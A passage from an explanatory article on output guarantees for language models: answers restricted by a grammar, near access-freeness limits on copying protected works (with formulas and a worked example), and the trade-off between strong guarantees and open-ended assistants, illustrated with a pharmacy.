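The guarantee covers the text of an answer but not whether the answer suits the question. "Yes, that is safe" may be a good reply to a question about a hand cream but a dangerous one to a question about mixing two medicines. The choice of answer can also reveal private information. If the list of allowed answers includes "That prescription is ready" and "We have no prescription in that name", a stranger could learn whether a neighbour is a customer. Ordinary software would have to check who is asking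 before the model chose between them.

A grammar can allow more variety, but its loosest rule limits what it can guarantee. Many developers make a model write in a fixed format so that other programs can read the output. If one field of that format can hold any text, the grammar guarantees the punctuation around the field but not its contents.

### A limit on copying

Another kind of guarantee leaves the model free to write anything but limits how likely it is to copy. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed it in 2023 under the name near access-freeness. It compares a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. In its strictest form, the model must satisfy

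$$P(y \mid x) \leq 2^{k}\,P_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt x and reply y, and for every protected work, each with its own safe model. The number k sets how much more likely a reply may become because of access to the work. If k is zero, access makes no reply more likely.

For example, if a safe model gives a passage from a novel a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> and k is 20, the limit is about a million times higher, at 10<sup>−15</sup>. That is too low to matter even at three billion replies a day.

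One way to meet the condition is to divide the training data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For every reply, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{Q_1(y \mid x),\, Q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Each novel is in only one half, so the model trained on the other half gives long passages from it very low probabilities. Taking the lower of the two probabilities therefore removes most of the effect of memorisation. Z, the total of these lower probabilities before rescaling, measures how closely the two models agree, and k is the logarithm of 1/Z to base 2. If Z is one half, k is 1, so access to the novel can at most double the probability of any reply.

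Long replies weaken this limit, because the two models' predictions diverge more as a text grows. Each model also learns from only half of the data, and the developer has to keep all copies of a work in the same half. If fans have quoted a novel on thousands of web pages, both models may memorise the quotations, and then neither is safe. Differential privacy has a similar weakness with repeated text.

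The limit also applies to each reply separately, so someone who requests a book in a thousand pieces gets a new allowance for each piece. Because the method compares models only by whether they had access to particular works, it doesn't prevent an insult that both would write.

### What a guarantee costs

A person can read 200 approved answers in an afternoon, but nobody can approve every possible reply in an open conversation. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10<sup>235</sup> replies of 50 tokens. A guarantee therefore has to come from a rule that a program can apply without error. A program can check whether a reply contains any ten-token run from a list, but it can't determine without error whether the reply would offend a particular customer, because that depends on the customer and the situation.

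Operators therefore have to choose between a strong guarantee and a general-purpose assistant, because the more freely a model can write, the narrower the guarantees anyone can make about its output. Operators can guarantee that a model won't copy listed text at any point in a conversation. To rule out every kind of unsuitable reply, people must first check all the possible replies and the situations in which the model may use them.

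The pharmacy could combine the two approaches by using approved answers for opening hours and prescriptions and letting the model write freely about less sensitive subjects, such as which sun creams are in stock. It would send questions about combining medicines to the pharmacist. In the free text, software could delete every long string of digits except the shop's public number. That would guarantee that no other phone number appeared in digits, but the model could still spell one out in words.
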